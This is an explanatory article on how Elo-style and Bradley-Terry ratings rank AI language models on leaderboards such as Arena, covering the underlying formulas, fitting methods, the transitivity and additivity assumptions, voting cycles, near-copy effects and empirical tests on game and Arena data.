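# Elo-style ratings of AI systems: what they measure and what they assume

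## How is an Elo-style rating computed, and what does the number say?

An Elo-style rating is a number that summarizes a competitor's results against other competitors. Chess federations have ranked players this way since the 1960s. Since 2023, the method has also become one of the most common ways to rank AI systems, especially the large language models behind chatbots. In a contest between two models, both answer the same request, and a rater, usually a person but sometimes another model, votes for the better answer. A rating is meaningful only when compared with another, because the difference between the two predicts how often one competitor will beat the other.

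### Elo's system for chess

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, devised the system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. FIDE, the world chess federation, followed in 1970. Elo observed that a player's strength shows only in results against other players, not in a list of moves. He treated a player's performance in each game as a random quantity, took its average to be the player's true skill, and estimated that average from wins, draws and losses. Elo used the normal distribution, but most current versions use the logistic curve, which is easier to calculate with and gives nearly the same predictions.

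In the logistic version, if player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Ra − Rb)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so the expected score is the probability of winning plus half the probability of drawing. A player who wins three-quarters of their games and loses the rest has an expected score of 0.75, as does a player who wins half and draws the rest. The formula doesn't predict how often draws occur, which matters more for chatbots, where ties are common.

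The number 400 is a choice of unit: a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the higher-rated competitor | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% | 1.06 to 1 |
| 100 points | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 points | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 points | 91% | 10 to 1 |

A contest between two systems ten points apart is very close to a coin toss, and it takes roughly 5,000 direct contests to tell the difference with reasonable confidence. As the lead grows, each extra point adds less to the expected score. The first 200 points raise it from 50% to 76%, and the next 200 raise it only to 91%.

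After each game the system compares the result with the expected score and moves the rating by a fraction of the difference:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected score)

Suppose a player rated 1500 beats a player rated 1700, with K set at 32. The 200-point gap gives the weaker player an expected score of 0.24. A win counts as 1, so the winner gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points, and the loser drops by the same amount. Their new ratings are 1524 and 1676. If the favourite had won, each rating would have changed by only about 8 points. If the underdog wins a second game, it gains about 23 points, slightly fewer than before, because the narrower gap has raised its expected score. A player whose rating is too low keeps scoring above expectation, and its rating rises until its results match its expected score.

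K sets how fast this happens. A large K gives recent games more weight, which suits a beginner who is improving quickly; a small K suits an established player. Chess organisations have commonly used 32 for novices and 16 for experienced players, and FIDE uses 10 for top players.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Elo ratings are appealing partly because a chess player can check a new one with a pocket calculator. AI leaderboard operators have every result in one file and ample computing power, and most now use a different procedure built on almost the same formula. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces this procedure to Ernst Zermelo in 1929; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952.

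The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a positive strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, A beats B with probability a/(a + b), so a competitor of strength 3 has a 75% chance of beating one of strength 1. If each competitor's score is the logarithm of its strength, the log-odds of A beating B equal A's score minus B's score. This is Elo's logistic formula in other units. Multiplying the base-10 logarithm of a strength by 400 converts it to Elo points, so odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a gap of about 191 points.

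The ratings are calculated differently, usually by maximum likelihood. For any set of ratings, the formula gives a probability for each recorded result, and the product of these probabilities measures how well the ratings fit the whole record. A computer searches for the ratings that make this product as large as possible. With two models and 100 votes, 64 of them for A, those ratings are 100 points apart, as in the table. With many models, the best-fitting ratings predict the same total number of wins for each model as it actually had. The calculation is a form of logistic regression, which standard software can do.

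The fit also predicts results for pairs that have never met. If A wins 64% of its contests against B, and B wins 64% against C, the fit places A 200 points above C and predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. This assumes that A's advantage over B and B's advantage over C add up.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating leaves every predicted win rate unchanged. Votes therefore can't determine where the scale begins, and someone has to choose. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sets one model's score to zero; another common convention makes all the scores sum to zero. Leaderboards then shift and stretch the scores to look like chess ratings. A ranking script on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, uses a scale of 400 and a starting value of 1000. The *Ranking* page of TTS Arena, a site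 that compares synthetic voices, describes ratings centred on 1500.

A rating of 1500 on one leaderboard therefore can't be compared with 1500 on another. The same is true in chess, where the American player Tatev Abrahamyan had a rating of 2366 from FIDE and 2473 from the United States federation in April 2018. Even within one leaderboard, the gap between two ratings is meaningful only if contests connect the competitors, directly or through others. If two groups of models never compete against each other and have no opponents in common, the gap between the groups' ratings is arbitrary.

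### Updating one contest at a time, or fitting all of them at once

Elo's procedure is an online method that updates ratings after each contest and doesn't revisit earlier results, so the order of contests affects the final ratings. For example, two models might both start at 1000, with K at 32, and each win one contest against the other. If A wins first, it rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. B then earns more than 16 points for beating a higher-rated opponent, and finishes about three points ahead. If B wins first, A finishes ahead. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same two results gives the models equal ratings.

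For chess this behaviour is deliberate, since players improve and decline and last month's games are better evidence than those of ten years ago. But a language model with fixed weights does not improve or decline over time. Each Elo update is a small step toward the ratings that best explain the results, but the size of the step never shrinks, so the ratings keep fluctuating around those values however many contests are added. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, state that online scores therefore do not converge to the true ones, while batch scores do, provided that true scores exist.

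Arena, the public voting platform for AI models formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, began with the online method. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) reported the platform's first table after one week, with nine models and 4,700 votes. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) shows that the early code set K at only 4. The ratings still varied a good deal, and the operators began shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and using the resulting scores.

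In December 2023, with more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models, LMSYS, the academic group that started the platform, switched to the Bradley-Terry fit. Its post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that the whole history of votes was available and most of the models were static. The average ratings and the order of the models hardly changed, but the confidence intervals, which shuffling the votes had made too wide, became narrower. The new method required LMSYS to treat dated versions of a model as separate competitors, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, from March and June 2023, turned out to be 49 points apart. The post acknowledges that companies can change a model without changing its name, in which case the assumption of fixed skill fails without anyone noticing.

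*Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) has the most direct tests of how much the order of contests and the value of K can distort Elo ratings. It simulated 1,000 contests between two models, A and B, with a fixed chance of A winning, and computed online Elo ratings from a common start of 1400. It then reshuffled the same results and recomputed the ratings, up to 10,000 times. When A won 60% of contests or more, a single run was enough to rank the models reliably. When A won close to 50%, the two ratings kept crossing, and a single run could end with the weaker model on top. High values of K made this worse. Averages over at least 100 shuffles were stable.

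A very low K can also put ratings in the wrong order. In another simulation, A beat B 51% of the time and B beat C 75% of the time. With K at 1, even the average over 100 shuffles put B 20 points above A, because the updates were too small to move the ratings from their common starting value to the values the win rates implied. With K at 16, the average put A ahead by 7 points, the gap a 51% win rate implies, though a single run at that setting still had B ahead by 41. These reversals are better read as failures of the computation than as failures of transitivity, as Boubdir and colleagues present them, because A and C never met in the simulation and its results contained no contradiction.

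The team then used human judgments on 400 prompts, leaving out ties. Flan-t5-xxl, which won 64% of its contests against the smaller Flan-t5-xl, came out ahead at every setting. For two Dolly models with a split of 51 to 49, single runs were volatile, and stable ratings required 100 shuffles and a fairly small K. Even stable ratings can't show which Dolly model is better, because a 51 to 49 split in at most 400 votes is well within chance. Averaging over shuffles removes the noise that the order of contests adds, but not the noise in the votes.

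The batch fit doesn't use the order of the games or a K value, which solves the first problem. To address the second, a leaderboard needs to report its uncertainty accurately. Glicko, a chess system by the statistician Mark Glickman, and TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers built for video games with teams or many players, store an uncertainty with each rating, so a new player's rating changes faster than an experienced player's. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Glicko gave the most consistent rankings in tests on AI votes, especially where some models had far more comparisons than others.

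### One vote on Arena

A visitor to Arena types any request, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can vote for either answer, declare a tie, mark both as bad, or continue the conversation until one model seems better. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names immediately after the vote and counts only votes cast before the names appear. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but those votes don't count toward the rankings.

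Chiang and colleagues designed a rule that picks the two models at random but favours pairs for which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most. To stop frequent pairings from dominating the result, the fit weights each vote in inverse proportion to how often its pairing appears.

Arena discards some votes before fitting the ratings, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists the filters. One thins out the most repetitive prompts and removes about 10% of votes. Another drops conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity, under 4% of the total. A third filter has excluded users with statistically odd voting patterns since September 2025.

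The basic Bradley-Terry model allows only wins and losses, so ties need a rule. When LMSYS introduced the fit, it followed the chess convention of counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. This simplification is significant because ties have made up more than a third of the votes in Arena's data. It gives two models that constantly tie the same rating gap as two that each beat the other half the time.

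The remaining votes go into a single fit, which also adjusts for features of style such as length. Since May 2026, these have included votes from about a tenth of ordinary one-model chats, in which Arena swaps in two randomly chosen models and asks for a preference. These votes introduced two new biases, one toward the answer on the left and one toward models from the same company as the earlier part of the chat, so Arena added a term to the fit for each. LMArena published the code for the core calculation as an open-source package. Much of the press and some research still call the resulting scores Elo, but they are Bradley-Terry scores rescaled to Elo's range, as Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Hacking*.

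Each score has a confidence interval. Arena used to compute it by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random resamples of the votes and refitting the ratings each time. In July 2025 it switched to a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with much less computation. The intervals of Chiang and colleagues remain valid even if real win rates do not follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but in that case they describe the uncertainty about the best-fitting scores, so a narrow interval is not evidence that the scores fit well.

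Arena uses the intervals to derive a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks a model could hold. Suppose three models have intervals of 1522 to 1532, 1514 to 1526 and 1500 to 1510. The first two intervals overlap, so both models have a rank spread of 1 to 2. The third interval is entirely below the others, so that model can only be third. The leaderboard still shows a unique rank beside each model, and people tend to quote that rank rather than the spread.

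### Arena's size, and other users of such ratings

By January 2024 Arena had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, and 77% of the conversations were in English. On 22 November 2026 the main text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 9,241,799 votes and 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points. IBM's small Granite 4.1 8B had 1,305, and the 222-point gap gives Gemini an expected score of 78% against it. In the original 2023 table of nine models, Vicuna-13b was first and StableLM was last. On the 2026 leaderboard they ranked 393rd and last.

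The platform, now a company, runs separate leaderboards for areas including web search, images, video, documents and web development. Arena (2026) also splits the text votes by field, with about 3.1 million in software and IT. An "expert" leaderboard uses only the most demanding prompts, which made up 5.5% of the total when it opened in November 2025. The company relies largely on measures other than votes to evaluate AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

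Developers of chess and Go programs have reported progress in Elo points for decades. Codeforces, a programming contest site, gives its human entrants Elo-style ratings, which AI companies have also used to measure their models. Newer arenas mostly use the same Bradley-Terry fit but change the contest. Design Arena, for instance, puts four models through a bracket of five pairwise votes on the same design request. Other evaluations replace the human rater with a judge model, a language model that reads both answers and picks one. This makes votes cheap and quick to collect. The ratings are computed the same way, but they predict the judge model's preferences.

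## What does a single rating assume about who beats whom?

A rating system gives each competitor one number, which stays the same whoever the opponent is, and predicts each contest from the two competitors' numbers. This works only if the results of different pairs fit together in a particular way. Suppose A beats B in 75% of their contests and B beats C in 75% of theirs. How often A should beat C depends on what one assumes, and the Bradley-Terry model assumes enough to give an exact figure of 90%.

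### From a consistent order to additive odds

The weakest of the usual assumptions is weak stochastic transitivity, which means that competitors can be ranked so that each wins at least half its contests against every competitor ranked below it. In the example, the order has to be A, B, C, so A must beat C at least half the time.

Strong stochastic transitivity also requires that competitors can be ordered so that each one does at least as well against every opponent as those ranked below it. Since B beats C 75% of the time, A must beat C at least that often.

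The Bradley-Terry model also requires additivity, which means that log-odds add along a chain of competitors, or equivalently that odds multiply. If A's odds of beating B are 3 to 1 and B's odds of beating C are 3 to 1, then A's odds of beating C must be 9 to 1, a win rate of 90%. On the Elo scale, odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a gap of about 191 points, so the gap between A and C is about 382.

If A actually beats C 75% of the time, only additivity fails. Additivity would also fail at 97%, because that rate is too high. At 55%, strong transitivity fails as well, because A usually beats B but has a worse record than B against C. At 40%, the results form a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, so no order satisfies even weak transitivity.

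The Bradley-Terry fit produces ratings in all of these cases. The table shows the ratings when the three pairs meet equally often.

| A's actual win rate against C | What fails | Fitted gap, A to B and B to C | Predicted: A beats B | Predicted: A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Nothing | 191 points | 75% | 90% |
| 75% | Additivity | 131 points | 68% | 82% |
| 55% | Additivity and strong transitivity | 72 points | 60% | 70% |
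| 40% | All three (a cycle) | 35 points | 55% | 60% |

In the last row, the ratings predict that A will beat C 60% of the time, but C actually beats A 60% of the time. The ratings alone don't show this error, because three models with no cycle and real win rates of about 55%, 55% and 60% would get the same ratings.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an exact condition for additivity that doesn't involve fitting ratings. For every three competitors, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A must sum to zero. Equivalently, if each pair plays once, the outcome in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A must be as likely as the outcome with all three results reversed. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. If A beats C 90% of the time, each outcome has a probability of about 5.6%, so the condition holds. If A beats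 C only 75% of the time, the probabilities are about 14% and 5%, so it fails.

The 90% figure depends on the logistic curve. With the normal curve that Elo originally used, A would have to beat C 91% of the time. But Fang and colleagues point out that strong transitivity holds for a very broad class of models in which the chance of winning rises with the difference between two scores. Another curve from this class might therefore fit a result of 75%, but not one of 55% or 40%.

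Among n competitors there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, each with its own win rate, but the model has only n−1 free scores, because adding a constant to every score changes no prediction. With three competitors, it has to fit three win rates with two scores. Arena's 427 text models form 90,951 pairs, and the model has to fit all their win rates with 426 free scores. The formula therefore determines the great majority of the predicted win rates, whether or not they match the real ones.

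### When the opponent decides which skill matters

A single rating can still work when AI systems have several skills. If the weights on accuracy and clarity didn't change from vote to vote, each system's weighted total would serve as its rating. Balduzzi and colleagues make the same point about giving each competitor a list of ratings, which reduces to a single number if the weights are fixed.

A single rating predicts results poorly when the importance of a skill depends on the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, paper's ability to cover rock wins against rock but doesn't help against scissors. Elo gives all three moves the same rating, so it predicts an even contest for every pair, although the winner of each pair is certain.

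It takes only one extra number per player to produce such a cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, study a "disc game" in which each player has two numbers, u and v. The log-odds of player 1 beating player 2 are

u1 × v2 − v1 × u2

In a disc game, each player has two numbers, u and v, and the log-odds that player 1 beats player 2 are u1v2 − u2v1. If v equals 1 for everyone, this is u1 − u2, the ordinary Elo formula. If we instead treat u and v as coordinates and place three players evenly around a circle centred on zero, each player tends to beat one neighbour and lose to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors. A larger circle makes the wins more lopsided. Bertrand and colleagues proved that, apart from borderline cases, a disc game is fully cyclic if the players surround the centre and fully transitive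 if they don't. They also showed that any table of log-odds is a sum of disc games, at most one of which is transitive.

A mix of skills can make a single rating misleading even without a cycle. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, imagine three entrants in a pentathlon of archery, basketball, cycling, synchronized swimming and tennis. C finishes ahead of A in three of the five events and ahead of B in three, while A finishes ahead of B in four. C has a good claim to be the winner because it beats each rival in most events. But Elo rates A and C equal because each wins six of its ten comparisons, with A's large margin over B making up for its narrow loss to C.

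### When consistent voters disagree

On Arena a contest is a vote, so a cycle can come from the raters even if no rater is inconsistent. The standard example is the Condorcet paradox, which Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) apply to language models in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. Three equal groups of voters rank three answers:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
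|---|---|---|---|
| One-third of voters | A | B | C |
| One-third of voters | B | C | A |
| One-third of voters | C | A | B |

Two-thirds of the voters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so they don't produce a ranking, even though each voter has a clear one.

Liu and colleagues proved that, if no pair is exactly tied, a single score per answer can agree with every majority if and only if there is no such cycle. This is a weaker requirement than the Bradley-Terry model's, because the majority's choice only has to score higher, by any amount. When there is a cycle, any method that gives each answer one number and predicts that the higher number wins will therefore contradict at least one majority.

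Checking for cycles of three is enough, because any longer cycle includes three systems that form a cycle themselves. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

How often cycles occur depends on how much the voters agree. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, about 6% of all possible mixes of the six rankings of three answers produced a cycle. They also proved that if at least three voters rank the answers at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of answers grows. This still holds if voters favour some answers over others, within limits. But one cycle anywhere in a long list is enough to satisfy the result, and the number of answers needed to make a cycle likely can depend on the number of voters and the strength of their preferences.

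A cycle also doesn't always affect which answer ranks first. In another of the paper's examples, three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the votes. A Bradley-Terry fit would correctly rank the fourth answer first.

Disagreement among voters can break additivity even without a cycle. Suppose half of all voters read carefully and follow the Bradley-Terry model, preferring A to B 90% of the time, B to C 90% of the time, and therefore A to C 99% of the time. The other half vote at random. Across all votes, A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time each. Additivity then requires A to beat C 84% of the time, but A does so only 74% of the time. Fang and colleagues describe extensions that fit a separate set of scores to each hidden group of voters, and note that these extensions are notoriously hard to analyse.

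### Near-copies and Luce's choice axiom

The Bradley-Terry model is the two-option case of a general theory of choice that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959. Luce's choice axiom holds that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. In *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus*, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) distinguish this axiom, which covers menus of every size, from Luce's product rule, which covers choices between two options. Under the product rule, the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C, which is equivalent to additivity of the log-odds.

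The economist Gérard Debreu objected to the axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book. Suppose a listener is equally likely to choose a Debussy quartet or a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony. A shop then adds a second recording of the symphony, under a different conductor, and the listener likes it just as much as the first. Under Luce's axiom, the odds between any two of the three are even, so Debussy's chance falls from a half to a third. But a listener in the mood for Debussy has no reason to switch just because the shop has more Beethoven. More plausibly, Debussy keeps its half and the two recordings split the rest equally. The odds of choosing Debussy over the first recording then rise from even to 2 to 1, but the axiom requires them to stay the same.

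Later writers retold the example with a red bus and a blue bus. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) credit Debreu with identifying the main shortcoming of Luce's model and anticipating its best-known violation.

An Arena vote compares only two answers, so it can't show whether a third option would change the odds. Near-copies cause a related problem even in pairs. Suppose the listener splits evenly between Debussy and either recording of the symphony, but nearly always picks the second conductor's recording over the first's, because the two are so alike that the choice depends on the few details that differ. This violates additivity, which requires two recordings that each tie with Debussy to tie with each other.

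Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) turn this into a prediction about language models in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. A model's appeal in a given vote can be treated as its score plus a random element, which might reflect how well the prompt suits it. The logistic formula follows if these random elements are independent and have a particular distribution. But two versions of one model are likely to share part of the random element, since a prompt that suits one will often suit the other. The shared part cancels when a voter compares them, so the higher-scoring version should win more often than the formula predicts.

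If the random elements of two related models have a correlation of 0.5, and those of unrelated models have none, the log-odds between the related pair are about 1.4 times what the scores imply. A predicted win rate of 60% becomes 64%. Two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 showed a similar pattern. The larger won 64.7% of their 7,797 direct votes, not counting ties, while their results against the same other models implied 60.3%. Those rates correspond to gaps of about 105 and 73 Elo points, respectively.

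The explanation is less certain than the pattern. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that Arena's votes can't separate the effect of similarity within a single comparison from the effect of voters differing over traits that related models share. The pattern among near-copies may therefore be partly another result of disagreement among voters.

### What the rating measures when the model is false

When no set of ratings can reproduce all the win rates, the fit still matches each competitor's total number of wins. The fitted ratings therefore rank competitors by their average win rate against the whole field, also called the Borda score, if every pair meets equally often and there are enough contests for chance to average out. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) proved this in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* without assuming any form of transitivity.

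The formula converts a rating into an average expected score against the field. The conversion is the same for every competitor, and a higher rating gives a higher expected score. The fit sets each competitor's rating so that its expected score equals its actual average win rate, so a competitor with a higher average win rate always gets a higher rating. This holds even if some models compete more often than others, provided they all face the same mix of opponents.

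A Bradley-Terry ranking is therefore meaningful even if the model is false, but it ranks competitors by their performance against the whole field, which can differ from who beats whom. Under strong transitivity the two agree, because a competitor that beats another also does at least as well against every other opponent, so its average win rate can't be lower. Under weak transitivity alone they can conflict. Bertrand and colleagues give a family of examples in which A narrowly beats both B and C, while B beats C heavily. If A wins 55% of the time against each rival and B wins 95% against C, A's average win rate is 55% and B's is 70%. With equal matchmaking, B rates about 77 points above A, and the ratings predict that B will beat A 61% of the time, when B actually does so 45% of the time.

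Bertrand and colleagues count this as a failure of Elo. It is plainly a failure to predict how A does against B, but whether the ranking is wrong is open to argument. A is the better choice for someone who wants the model that wins every direct comparison, while B is better for someone who wants the most wins against this field. Lanctot and colleagues point to an old result in voting theory that makes some such choice unavoidable. It shows that no voting rule can meet two conditions at once without using chance. The first is that the rule always picks an option that beats every other. The second is that if two groups of voters separately agree on a winner, that option still wins when the groups are combined. Average win rates guarantee the second condition but not the first.

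Uneven matchmaking removes even the link to average win rates. Tang and colleagues constructed five players who satisfy strong transitivity, with player 1 the strongest and player 5 the weakest. Only four of the ten possible pairs ever meet:

| Contest | Result |
|---|---|
| Player 1 against player 2 | Player 1 wins 99% |
| Player 2 against player 4 | Player 2 wins 70% |
| Player 4 against player 5 | Player 4 wins 51% |
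| Player 3 against player 5 | Player 3 wins 99% |

Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of contests, but they never meet, so the fit can compare them only through players 4 and 5. Player 2 is modestly ahead of player 4, player 4 is barely ahead of player 5, and player 3 is far ahead of player 5. The fit therefore places player 3 about 644 points above player 2, which predicts that player 3, the weaker of the two head to head, would win 98% of their contests.

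More contests between the same pairs would not correct this error, and the usual checks would not reveal it. When Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 contests, the bootstrap intervals for the two players were far apart, so the wrong order looked reliable. The ratings also fit the observed results perfectly, because four free scores can always match the win rates of four pairs linked in a chain. Only contests between players who had not yet met could expose the error.

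This is an extreme design, and Arena's votes connect its models much more densely. But Arena's matchmaking has not been uniform either. In the data Tang and colleagues examined, models tended to meet opponents of similar strength, with a correlation of 0.37 between opponents' ratings. Arena's original design gives more weight to votes from rare pairings, which brings the fit closer to what uniform matchmaking would produce, but this can't help with pairs that have no votes.

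### A second pair of scissors

Even when every player meets every other equally often, an average win rate depends on who is in the field. Suppose rock, paper and scissors each win 90% of the time against the one they normally beat. Each then has an average win rate of 50%, so all three get the same rating. Now add a second scissors, which wins half its games against the first and has the same win rates against rock and paper. Rock's average rises to about 63% and paper's falls to about 37%, while each scissors stays at 50%.

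| Competitor | Against rock | Against paper | Against each scissors | Average win rate | Rating relative to scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | – | 10% | 90% | 63% | +72 |
| Each scissors | 10% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Paper | 90% | – | 10% | 37% | −72 |

With two scissors in the field, rock rates about 72 points above scissors and 144 above paper. The ratings predict that rock will beat paper 70% of the time, though paper still beats rock 90% of the time. Rock's rating rose because it has two opponents to beat, and paper's fell because it has two to lose to, although no player's skill changed. With ten scissors, rock's lead over paper grows to about 515 points. Balduzzi and colleagues use a similar example to show that adding copies of the opponents a competitor beats inflates its rating.

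Adding copies of a system can also change which system ranks first when there is no cycle. In the earlier example, A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and A beats C 55% of the time. With one copy of each, A rates highest. With three copies of C, B's average win rate becomes 62.5% and A's becomes 60%, so B moves into first place, even though A still beats B 75% of the time.

Strong transitivity would rule out this reversal, because if A does at least as well as B against every opponent, no mix of opponents can give B the better average. The gaps between ratings can still be badly wrong. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. The fitted ratings predict that A will beat C 78% of the time when there is one copy of each, but only 63% when there are ten copies of B. Most of the contests then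 involve a B, so the fit gives more weight to B's close results against A and C than to the direct results between A and C.

AI leaderboards contain many near-copies because developers release the same model in several sizes and dated versions. A developer could also enter variants deliberately to gain rank. Some rating methods, including the Nash averaging of Balduzzi and colleagues and the method in *Deviation Ratings* (2025), give the same result however many exact copies enter, but the Bradley-Terry fit does not guarantee this.

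## How often do real results break these assumptions?

Almost every large set of results that researchers have tested violates the Bradley-Terry model. Usually additivity fails, which makes some predicted win rates wrong, often by only a few percentage points, but leaves the order of the competitors largely intact. Cycles are rarer and occur in games and in judge models' verdicts on single questions, but there is little sign of them among language models ranked on thousands of votes.

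### Seven games and Arena

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on records of chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, the board game Renju and the card game Hearthstone, and on 1.5 million Arena votes. They split each dataset randomly into two halves and fitted ratings to one half. They then fitted the model to the other half twice, with and without the first half's ratings as extra predictors. If the model is true, the extra ratings should improve the fit only by chance, because the second fit already estimates each competitor's strength. They used a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the improvement was larger than that.

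The test rejected the model for six of the eight datasets, but not for Arena or Hearthstone. For those two, Tang and colleagues built a second version of the test with extra predictors taken from a disc game, and it rejected the model for both (p = 0.001 for Arena). A further check, which used only the ratings available before each contest, rejected the model for all eight datasets, though for Renju and StarCraft at only one of two settings.

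With 11.6 million chess games, a tiny departure from the model is enough for a test to reject it, so these rejections don't show how wrong the model is. They don't show that additivity is the assumption at fault either, because the tests also assume that skill is fixed, and human players improve and decline.

Prediction accuracy is a better guide to the size of the problem. Tang and colleagues predicted each result from the earlier ones using Elo, TrueSkill, a disc-game model that has eight numbers per player and can represent cycles, and a tally of each pair's past results. The table shows each method's average log loss, which is higher when the method gave less probability to the actual result. Lower is better, and giving each side a 50% chance in every contest scores 0.693.

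| Dataset | Contests per competitor | Elo | TrueSkill | Eight numbers per player | Tally for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.604 | 0.600 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Go | 60 | 0.644 | 0.632 | 0.637 | – |
| Chess | 125 | 0.639 | 0.631 | 0.639 | – |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.676 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
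| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

In the first six rows, a method with one rating per player always did best, although the Bradley-Terry model had failed the test on all six. Tang and colleagues explain this by dividing each method's loss into two parts: the loss that its best possible fixed numbers would have produced, and the extra loss, called regret, from having to learn those numbers as results come in. A richer model lowers the first part but raises the second. The tennis data, for example, contain 190,230 matches among 7,245 players, who form 26 million possible pairs. Most pairs never met, so a tally of each pair's results provides no information about them, whereas Elo uses every match a player has played to estimate that player's rating.

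Each Elo update is a step of online gradient descent. If K shrinks at a suitable rate, the average regret per game is therefore guaranteed to fall toward zero as games accumulate, whatever the real win rates are. Elo will then eventually predict about as well as the best fixed set of ratings, but its predictions may still be poor if no set of ratings fits well.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the amount of data was responsible by cutting the Go records down to 480 very active players, which raised the average from about 60 games per player to 2,150. The eight-number model had predicted better than Elo but worse than TrueSkill on the full records, and it beat both on the reduced set. They also simulated games from fixed tables of win rates, including one for the agents of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, and varied only the number of games. Elo did better with few games and the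 richer model did better with many. The success of single ratings on the human games is therefore weak evidence that their assumptions hold, and mostly shows that the records contain too little data to support a more complicated model.

Hearthstone and Arena both have plenty of data, but their results differed. The Hearthstone competitors are 27 types of deck, and some decks are good against particular others. Elo barely beat a coin toss there, while the eight-number model's improvement over a coin toss was about two and a half times as large. On Arena the extra numbers didn't help, despite some 23,000 votes per model. Even with the whole record available in advance, the best eight-number fit was hardly better than the best single ratings. So the Bradley-Terry model's failure on Arena doesn't come from a large pattern of some models countering others, as decks do in Hearthstone.

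### Cycles in games

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) claims that cycles are most common among strategies of middling strength. A strategy here is a complete plan that fixes a move for every position. The spinning top is a picture of all the strategies for a game, arranged by overall strength from bottom to top, with the width at each level showing how many cycles exist there. The bottom is narrow because very bad strategies lose to nearly everything. The middle is wide because many styles are about equally good overall and each has others that it counters. The shape narrows again near the top, where skill matters more than style.

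As part of their argument, Czarnecki and colleagues proved that enormous cycles exist. Suppose each player can pass n bits of information to the other through their moves before either has lost the chance to win. Then, for any pattern of wins and losses among about 2^n strategies, the game contains strategies that produce it. Roughly, the strategies use their early moves to identify themselves, then play out the result that the pattern assigns to that pair. Even noughts and crosses allows 47 such strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies.

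Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that no one trying to win would play like this. Their proof shows that cycles are possible, but data is needed to find out whether actual players form them. They sorted strategies from nine games into layers of similar strength and used the number in each layer as a measure of cyclic behaviour. They found the spinning-top shape in all nine games.

Later studies found non-transitivity in human play. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counted three-way cycles in games from two online chess servers, and *JiangJun* (2023) analysed more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess). In both studies, cyclic behaviour was strongest at middle skill levels and weaker toward the lowest and highest levels.

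Counts of cycles need care because chance also produces them. If three equally strong players each play one another once, the results form a cycle a quarter of the time. Middling players usually have many rivals of nearly equal strength, so some of the extra cycles among them could come from playing too few games to show who is stronger. Cycles tend to be rarer among the strongest players, but strong Go programs have lost to otherwise weak opponents built to beat them.

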